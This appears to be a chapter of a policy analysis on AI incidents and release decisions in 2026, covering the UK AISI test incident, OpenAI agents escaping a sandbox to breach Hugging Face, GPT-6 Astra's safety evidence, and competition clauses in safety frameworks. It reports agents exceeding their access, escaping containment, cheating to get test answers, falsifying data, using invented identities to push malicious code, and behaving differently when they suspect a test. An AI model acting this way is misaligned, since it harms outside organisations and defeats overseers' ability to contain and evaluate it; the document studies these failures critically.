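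Closer review also found milder problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company said the cases it had found had minimal impact. It plans to publish such reports more often, separately from its system cards and risk reports, so that outsiders can learn of faults without waiting for the next release.

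### The British test

Britain's AI Security Institute found its incident much sooner, though partly by luck. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the unsanctioned activity to July 25–28, so some of it began up to three days before the alert.

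The institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the reviewer. The reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

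The rate of nine runs in 43 (21%) is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. The institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity classifiers and deliberately given it internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions cannot fully explain the behavior.

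The alert came from general security monitoring, since UK AISI had no system monitoring the evaluation itself. An agent that had not used Tor might have gone on for longer. The institute also acknowledges that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. A developer can make the same mistake with any safeguard it carries over from one release to the next. One remedy is to have old permissions expire when a more capable model arrives, unless someone renews them.

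### Choosing a response

A developer that finds a problem in a released model can patch the model, restrict access to it, withdraw it, or leave it available while investigating.

| Response | Example | When it may be enough | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Anthropic's classifier gap | The developer knows the cause and can check the repair | Earlier harm, and similar faults elsewhere |
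| Restrict | Grok's image edits | The harm comes from one feature or one group of users | Misuse by anyone who keeps access |
| Withdraw | GPT-4o update | The harm is serious, or a safer version is ready | Anything people have already made with the model |
| Leave available | Mythos 5, for vetted partners | Harm is unlikely in actual use, and other safeguards work | The fault itself |

Patching is usually the least disruptive option, but it depends on a correct diagnosis, which Anthropic did not have in July. When the cause is uncertain, restricting the model gives staff time to investigate and spares most customers a full shutdown. A developer can make withdrawal easier by keeping the previous version ready to run, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o. If customers have built products on abilities that no older model has, withdrawal is far more disruptive, and staff will need stronger evidence before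 they recommend it.

It helps to decide what will trigger a pause before the release, when nobody yet has to defend a live product. According to Scott in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, OpenAI told teams after the Hugging Face incident to pause activity if they could not quickly rule out a false alarm. Under this rule, the people who want to continue have to show that it is safe.

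Few companies have explained what they would do if a model began acting against them. Scott reports that Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their published containment plans. OpenAI scored highest, with three out of five, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. The grades cover only published plans, and a company may have a good one that it keeps private. It may do so for legal reasons, because breaking a specific public promise could expose it to a claim of deceptive marketing. It could still show the plan to an outside evaluator, who could confirm that it names a trigger and a person with the power to act on it.

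### Deadlines for telling others

The law sets deadlines for reporting some incidents to the authorities.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
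| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |

These deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. A company therefore misses no deadline while an incident sits unnoticed in a transcript, as the January break-in did for seven months. The definitions also leave a lot out. California's covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. It probably wouldn't cover a break-in that injured nobody or a disabled filter that led to no known misuse.

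The company therefore largely decides whether the public hears about such cases. Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins within a week of finding them. It disclosed the classifier gap on August 14, about four months after closing it. In September, Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether the three break-ins were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed the fourth, which it had found in August, on September 9.

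Fast disclosures can contain mistakes, as Anthropic's July account did. To allow for this, the European code provides for a short first report, regular updates while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Companies could do the same for the public and mark their first explanation as provisional. Organisations whose systems a model has entered need to hear first, because they may have to change passwords and look for further damage.

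A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives it no reason to search for incidents, and might discourage it from searching. Regulators could correct this by requiring developers to check their own records whenever a competitor reports a new kind of failure. Anthropic did this voluntarily in July and, in a day, found break-ins it had missed for months.

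## A full example: OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it changed how OpenAI prepared its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, about six weeks after admitting the break-in. Astra was better at hacking than any model OpenAI had released before, but OpenAI argued that it was also better behaved and had stronger safeguards.

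### The Hugging Face incident

On July 8, OpenAI began testing models with ExploitGym, in which agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal one. According to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's research environment and then in Hugging Face's systems in an attempt to steal the solutions to the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

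*OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the internal model drove most of the activity and that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. That left the test environment's isolation as the main protection.

OpenAI had some warning that the barriers around its agents were weak. According to its technical report, agents used Artifactory, a shared store of software packages, to communicate with one another in May. A few days before the Hugging Face breach, agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation of the outage found that agents had compromised Artifactory. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, according to Willison (2026), five days before OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible.

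OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

Astra took no part in the break-in. OpenAI says its later tests suggest the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. That is relevant to customers, who use models with those safeguards on, but less reassuring about the models OpenAI trains and tests without them.

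### From the first warning to the release

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, and announced this the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the assessment was preliminary. OpenAI nevertheless immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

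On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. The company used the time to isolate its research systems more thoroughly from the internet and to extend its monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models it covers. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should stop the activity.

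The pause was a real sacrifice, but a partial one. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28. Because that run was for future versions of Astra, restarting it did not make the model released six days later any safer. OpenAI made this separate decision to build something more capable four days before announcing that Astra had reached the Critical level.

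The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it may have learned about some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. On this version, Astra succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a web browser and an operating system, supervising it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a build of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

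Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, was less sure that the model could beat the best defences. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI may have rated the model slightly too high, which is safer than rating it too low because the higher rating triggered stronger safeguards.

On September 1, OpenAI announced the Critical rating and its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. Two days later, it released Astra with different levels of access.

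| User | What Astra will do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Defensive work such as reviewing code; it completed 2.4% of test requests for a demonstration attack | Standard filters and monitoring |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Refuses most hacking requests that could serve either attack or defence | Closer monitoring |
| Daybreak Blue, for security work | Finds and fixes flaws; it completed 92% of test requests for a demonstration attack | Vetting and stronger account security |
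| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Some sensitive biology that the public version blocks | Vetting of the organisation and its purpose |

At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. The gap between 2.4% and 92% suggests how much of that work they would block. Defenders often need a demonstration attack to prove that a flaw is serious, and anyone outside the programme would have to write one without Astra's help.

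### The evidence for better behaviour

OpenAI supported its decision mainly by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Astra | Sol | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking | 91.5% | 59% | The attacks were designed to beat earlier models |
| Attempts on off-limits targets in a hacking test | None | 56% of runs | One kind of task, with two planted targets |
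| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 | 73 | An AI monitor did the counting |
| Harmful outcomes in office tasks, with the usual rules on asking permission | 3.0% | 8.0% | The tasks were deliberately difficult |

The jailbreak comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI used AI attackers to write prompts that would get past its GPT models, so Sol's low score is unsurprising. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise them all. Still, of the five jailbreak categories, Astra scored lowest on hacking, the only area where OpenAI had rated it Critical. It refused more than 97% of the biology attacks, though attacks in different categories may not be equally hard.

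A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of attacks succeeded. If a person made ten attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.59, or 59%

OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for the refusal rate, which implies a 44% to 71% chance of at least one failure to refuse in ten attempts. At Sol's refusal rate, that chance would be more than 99%.

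Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal could have a better than 59% chance of success, while one who keeps sending variations of the same bad idea could have a much lower chance. OpenAI also tested the model without the classifiers and account bans that protect the public product. If those layers stopped 95% of the harmful answers that got past the model (an invented figure), the chance of a success in ten attempts would be about 4%, or higher if prompts that get past the model also tend to get past the classifiers. Even with a harmful answer, an attacker would still have much to do to complete an attack on a bank or a power grid.

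For the test of off-limits targets, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and made the answer easier to get by breaking into a nearby system that was not part of the task. Sol tried this in about 56% of runs and Astra in none, although Astra solved only 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not train Astra on tasks made to resemble that incident, so the result is some evidence that Astra had learned to avoid cheating more generally. But Astra's written reasoning often considered whether the task was impossible on purpose, so it may have behaved well partly because it suspected a trap.

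The simulation was closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took real tasks that employees had given Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next turn, with another AI model simulating the tools. A serious flag meant the user would probably not have expected the action and would have strongly objected to it. When one user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

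The drop from 73 flags to 34 is too large to be due to chance. Astra said it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but these stated suspicions don't explain the drop. The gap in flags between the models was slightly wider when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model voiced suspicion. Astra's rate was still about 630 serious flags per million tasks. OpenAI treats the simulation mostly as evidence about use of the model within the company, because customers use it differently.

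### What outside testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned exercise, which it had not done in OpenAI's tests with planted targets. The institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to get the code accepted, much as agents had done in the institute's own July incident. Nobody was harmed, because all of this was simulated.

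When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Customers can therefore greatly reduce the risk by telling Astra exactly what is off limits. But OpenAI cannot count on every customer to do so, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also in a situation their developer had not foreseen.

Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that it is in a simulation, the 12% figure is much less worrying. Mythos 5, though, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation while breaking into a real organisation's systems.

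Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra also voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of samples, and in 51% at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that, given this level of awareness and the short testing time, the low rates were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned.

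The results on misuse were better. Four private companies attacked the model with its safeguards in place and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing attacks, and the company added defences against them. One part of the searches used about 200,000 GPU-hours, and the attackers could read Astra's private reasoning. Whether an outside tester finds a serious jailbreak therefore depends partly on how much time and computing power the tester has.

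SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards blocked 82.9% of the requests they should have blocked, up from 66.2% for Sol. They also blocked nearly 5% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI kept Astra's biology classification at High, below Critical.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI disclosed several remaining risks. It expects that some universal jailbreaks exist. Astra still sometimes went beyond the access it had been given. The new monitor, which checks the model's actions in customers' tasks and can stop some of them, may miss misbehaviour or step in too late. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

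Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, called the combination of better behaviour and less visibility an uncomfortable trade-off. The reduced visibility also makes the simulation harder to interpret, because the monitor that counted the flags relied on the models' reasoning. Missed faults could explain the entire fall in flags only if the monitor caught Astra's faults less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for obvious damage, such as deleted data, but more plausible for subtle faults.

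OpenAI said it went ahead because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions, which made the company "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public".

That reason does not show that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, as the framework requires, because a model can be safer than its predecessor and still not be safe enough. Sol was also a poor benchmark, since it had just taken part in a break-in at another company. OpenAI had rated Sol only High for hacking, so its safeguards had never had to meet the Critical standard.

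The comparison also leaves out how much more damage Astra could do, so a lower fault rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm. In a test on software resembling the kind OpenAI uses in its own systems, Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets, while Sol broke through one.

OpenAI had a better argument than the comparison, one about the actual level of risk, but gave it less prominence. To cause severe harm, an attacker would have to get past Astra's refusals, then the classifiers, then the checks on accounts, and keep doing so long enough to complete an attack. A misbehaving model would have to do serious damage before the monitor stopped it. The red-teaming results support the part about attackers, but the institute's simulated attacks make the part about the model's own behaviour more doubtful.

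OpenAI did not publish enough for readers to follow this argument in full. It names three kinds of catastrophe that its safeguards must prevent: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into the financial system. It publishes no estimate of the remaining risk for any of them. The system card summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI keeps private partly because it could help attackers. That report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient.

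OpenAI also does not explain in its public case why it chose a general release. It could have given Astra only to vetted organisations for a few months, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI says it wants the benefits of AI to be widely available, and its *GPT-6 Astra* promotes the model's abilities in science, software and professional work. Those benefits are real, but the framework's test for whether safeguards are good enough does not include them. If they influenced the decision, OpenAI should have said how much.

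My reading of the public evidence would support a narrower conclusion than OpenAI's.

It is good evidence that Astra resisted misuse better than Sol and behaved better in most tests, but much weaker evidence that the remaining risk from a Critical model was small enough for a general release.

### What happened after the release

Demand for Astra strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that by September 11 the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

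On September 20, one of OpenAI's internal research models escaped the limits on its training environment. It found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to end the run by hand. A rule OpenAI had announced in August required staff to stop the run within half an hour unless they could establish that the alert was a false alarm.

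OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It also abandoned the training run involved and planned to start again with better alignment training. This pause was separate from the one in August and came about three weeks after OpenAI decided its training environment was secure enough to restart its largest run.

The escape did not involve the public version of Astra, so it is not direct evidence that the release was a mistake. But OpenAI had modelled Astra's public monitoring on its internal system, and had told customers that the public monitoring could stop unauthorised activity. In September, the internal system detected the problem quickly but failed to stop it, so tests of this kind of safeguard need to cover stopping unauthorised activity as well as detecting it.

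OpenAI kept releasing products in the meantime. On September 22, it added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High for hacking and gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models. On September 29, two days before the pause ended, it launched "dots", agents that run on Astra and work continuously across a user's email, messages and other tools.

The tests of dots revealed a weakness that shorter tests would have missed. OpenAI gave the agents a series of related tasks in which the limits on what they could do kept changing. The agents moderately overstepped their limits in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, but the longer an agent works, the more chances it has to act on a permission that applied only to an earlier task.

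In October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed frontier training with stronger defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI's own models, acting as attackers, had found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. By November, the company had a system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This system would have made a large difference on September 20 if someone had given the order.

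OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's public tests. That result is consistent with OpenAI's claim that its alignment training was improving, but it doesn't show whether the original Astra was safe enough in September, since GPT-6.2 is a different model.

### Which steps outsiders can check

Outsiders can check the early steps of the decision much better than the last one.

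| Step | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| What happened at Hugging Face | Largely; outside investigators read the transcripts and published their findings |
| The Critical rating | Partly; Irregular ran its own tests, but OpenAI is withholding details of flaws that may still be open |
| The training pauses | Hardly; the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of what stopped and when |
| Astra's resistance to misuse | Partly; anyone can test the public product, but not the model without its outer safeguards |
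| Astra's behaviour in OpenAI's offices | Hardly; the tasks and the monitor are private |
| Whether the safeguards were sufficient | No; the full argument is in the internal Safeguards Report |

OpenAI can reasonably keep parts of that report private, because a list of weak points would help attackers. It could still let an outside team read the whole report and publish a conclusion, on terms like those it gave the investigators of the Hugging Face incident. The team could say whether the evidence supported the word "sufficiently" without revealing how any safeguard works.

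The decision to restart the large training run on August 28 is even harder to examine, because training runs don't come with system cards. A month later, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. If OpenAI wrote such a document for the August run, an outside reviewer could compare it with what happened on September 20.

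## Whether competition drives release decisions

OpenAI released Astra without publicly showing that the remaining risk was small enough. Critics of the AI industry attribute this to competition. They argue that a company that waits loses customers, researchers and investors to one that does not, so it releases the model and makes the best safety argument it can.

The general criticism that competition drives release decisions is almost impossible to disprove, because a company can be in a race and still have good evidence that its model is safe. It can be tested for a single release by asking whether the company, with the same evidence, would have released the model later or not at all if it had no rivals.

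Competition is distinct from the ordinary wish to make money. A developer with no rivals might still release a risky model to pay for its computers, but it could test the model for another three months without losing customers to a competitor. Competition can also affect a release long before launch, by shortening the tests or lowering the standard the model has to meet.

### What would count as evidence

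It is hard to prove that competition drove a release decision, because nobody can repeat the release without the competitors. The best available evidence would be an internal record, written before the decision, in which safety staff advise waiting and executives overrule them because a competitor is about to launch. A written rule that relaxes a safety requirement when competitors behave badly would be nearly as good, since it shows how the company intends to decide. Launch dates could also help. If a developer tested briefly whenever a competitor was close and much longer when the developer was well ahead, the schedule would depend on something other than the test results.

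The criticism that competition drives release decisions would look weaker if a company lost business by holding back a finished model while a rival sold a similar one, or if it kept a safety promise after the promise had become expensive. A delay is weaker evidence against the criticism when no rival has a comparable model, because customers have nowhere else to go.

Outsiders lack the internal records that would show whether competition drives release decisions, and the timing of events is only suggestive. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that OpenAI's April 2025 framework came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In the framework, OpenAI explains that it can now improve and deploy models more often, so it needs automated tests that suit a faster pace, with occasional deeper studies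 to check them. Although automated tests may well be a better use of resources, OpenAI was adapting its tests to its release schedule, and a company without rivals could more easily have delayed releases to allow slower testing.

Written rules are much better evidence, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that mention their competitors.

### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It replaced that promise on February 24, 2026. Jared Kaplan, its Responsible Scaling Officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, which also quotes this remark, reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently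 suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

In the new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which companies acting separately produce a worse result than they could together. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic gave up the promise before facing this situation, which it wrote "has not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It kept that sentence in the July edition.

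Competition was one reason for the change. Another, according to Anthropic's announcement, was that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

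Anthropic gave two further reasons: governments had moved towards promoting competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards it might need later were beyond any single company. The research institute RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible" to meet.

Competition only partly explains why Anthropic's old requirements were hard to meet, because a company with no rivals would face the same ambiguous tests and the same state hackers. But competition is central to Anthropic's explanation of why it would not stop. Under the old promise, a company with no rivals would have had to stop until it could meet the standard, and the main harm to the world would have been a delay in AI's benefits. Anthropic's reason for carrying on is that other developers would continue without it.

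The best defence of the change is that it is honest. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but this would have undermined the policy's purpose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It also welcomes the new risk reports, but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

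GovAI worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That would matter because rivals have copied Anthropic's safety measures before. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. Competition can spread safeguards as well as erode them, but when a company drops a promise because rivals have not matched it, those rivals face less pressure to do so.

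The honesty defence also implies that the old promise was never good evidence of how Anthropic would behave under pressure, if the company would have broken it once keeping it meant a serious sacrifice. Customers and officials should be equally cautious about other developers' unconditional promises when keeping them has never required much sacrifice.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with three commitments that depend on where its competitors stand. The first two cover models it calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research, and the third applies more generally.

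| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
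| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment nearly answers the test question for these future models. If Anthropic has a model with an incomplete safety argument, it must wait while it has a significant lead. If a competitor catches up, Anthropic no longer has to wait, even though neither the model nor the evidence about it has changed.

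Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if it is level with one careless competitor, because it then has no lead and cannot say that every competitor has contained the risk. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the commitments do not cover, which leaves the decision to its own judgement when competitive pressure would be greatest. It also expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

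These rules don't explain the releases of 2026, because Anthropic has not said that any of its models crossed the threshold. They may matter soon, though, given METR's findings on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research, and the company may well be in the lead. In its next risk report, Anthropic could usefully say whether it believes it has a significant lead and what evidence would convince it that the lead was gone.

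### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's announcement of the framework said more briefly that "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that wording.

The framework requires OpenAI to first rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system. OpenAI may then lower its requirements only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

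Under these conditions, OpenAI could not use the clause secretly or on the basis of a rumour about a competitor's plans. But it could weaken its safeguards a lot and still be more protective than the rival. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61%. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

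If several developers had the same clause, they could all gradually lower their safeguards to just above the weakest in the industry. Attackers might not gain much at first, since they could already use the model with the weakest safeguards. But if its developer later fixed or withdrew that model, the others' lowered safeguards would become the easiest to beat. The clause includes no rule for when OpenAI would have to raise its safeguards again.

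Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the risk from rivals' models when it judges a release, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce publicly when this affects the result. The lack of an announcement therefore doesn't show that rivals had no influence.

Anthropic has a stricter procedure. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison affected the decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But it has to give this explanation only if it has itself judged the absolute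 risk from systems like its own, across the industry, to be high.

### When the marginal-risk argument works

The reasoning behind these clauses is that a model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Whether this is true depends on how the harm would happen, as two hypothetical cases show.

In the first case, five companies offer equally capable models with equally good safeguards. An attacker can use any of them and has a 10% chance of success. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker switches to another and still has a 10% chance. But if all five withdrew, the risk would disappear. The five marginal risks therefore add up to zero, even though the total risk is 10%.

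In the second case, the models cause harm separately, and each adds an independent 2% chance of a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 9.6%

If one company withdraws its model, the chance falls to:

1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup> ≈ 7.8%

| Invented case | All five models available | One withdrawn | All five withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker who can use any of the models | 10% | 10% | 0% |
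| Separate risks of 2% from each model | 9.6% | 7.8% | 0% |

The total risk is similar in both cases, but one company's withdrawal removes none of it in the first case and nearly a fifth in the second. To use the marginal-risk argument, a developer has to show that its situation resembles the first case, meaning that anyone who would do harm with its model could do the same harm about as easily with a model already available.

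The claim that releasing another model adds little risk is most plausible for a novice who wants information that several chatbots will give after similar jailbreaks. Even then, the models are rarely perfect substitutes. Five models with different filters give a persistent attacker five chances to find a weakness, so an extra model can add some risk even if it is no more capable than the others.

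The argument is much weaker for misalignment. If OpenAI had not run the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, no competitor's model would have broken in instead. Accidents inside a company therefore resemble the second case. Accidents among customers fall in between, because some customers would switch to a rival whose models had similar faults.

The argument that a release adds little risk because similar models are already available fails for the first model to reach a dangerous ability. Suppose an attacker has no chance of success with existing models and a 10% chance per year with the new one. The full 10% is then marginal risk. The developer might reply that rivals will catch up in six months. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, releasing six months early still adds about a 5% chance of an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and defenders lose six months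 of preparation time. The release may also speed up rivals' models by proving that the ability is achievable and giving them a product to match.

Anthropic was roughly in the position of a first developer in April, when it used Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. A company that cared only about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models already pose, could have made the same decision, because there were few comparable models to cite as a reason for release. The second and third such models will better test whether developers consider more than marginal risk, because their developers can argue that the first model already poses similar risks.

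A developer that treats its model as replaceable when weighing the risks of release must do the same when weighing the benefits. If rivals' models are such close substitutes that withdrawing its model would prevent no harm, the public would also lose little, because users would switch. Most of the remaining benefit goes to the company, in revenue and a place at the frontier. To defend the release as good for society, the company then has to show that the world is safer with it at the frontier, as Anthropic's "race to the top" argument tries to do.

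A reader who finds the argument in a system card can check whether it meets three conditions. The rival's model should already be available to the same people, be at least as capable in the relevant area, and have safeguards no better than the new model's. A model that a rival is only expected to launch meets none of these conditions. Even when all three hold, the argument shows only that one company can do little alone. The five companies in the first case could still remove the whole risk by acting together.

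### Resignations, delays and withheld models

Several people with inside knowledge think the companies are being reckless. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) by Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

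Robinson's criticism deserves attention because someone who leads the writing of a safety report is well placed to notice when the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. But a broken culture could result from pressure to beat a rival, bad management, or sincere disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. In the reported accounts, neither person who resigned identifies a model that the company would have held back if it had no competitors.

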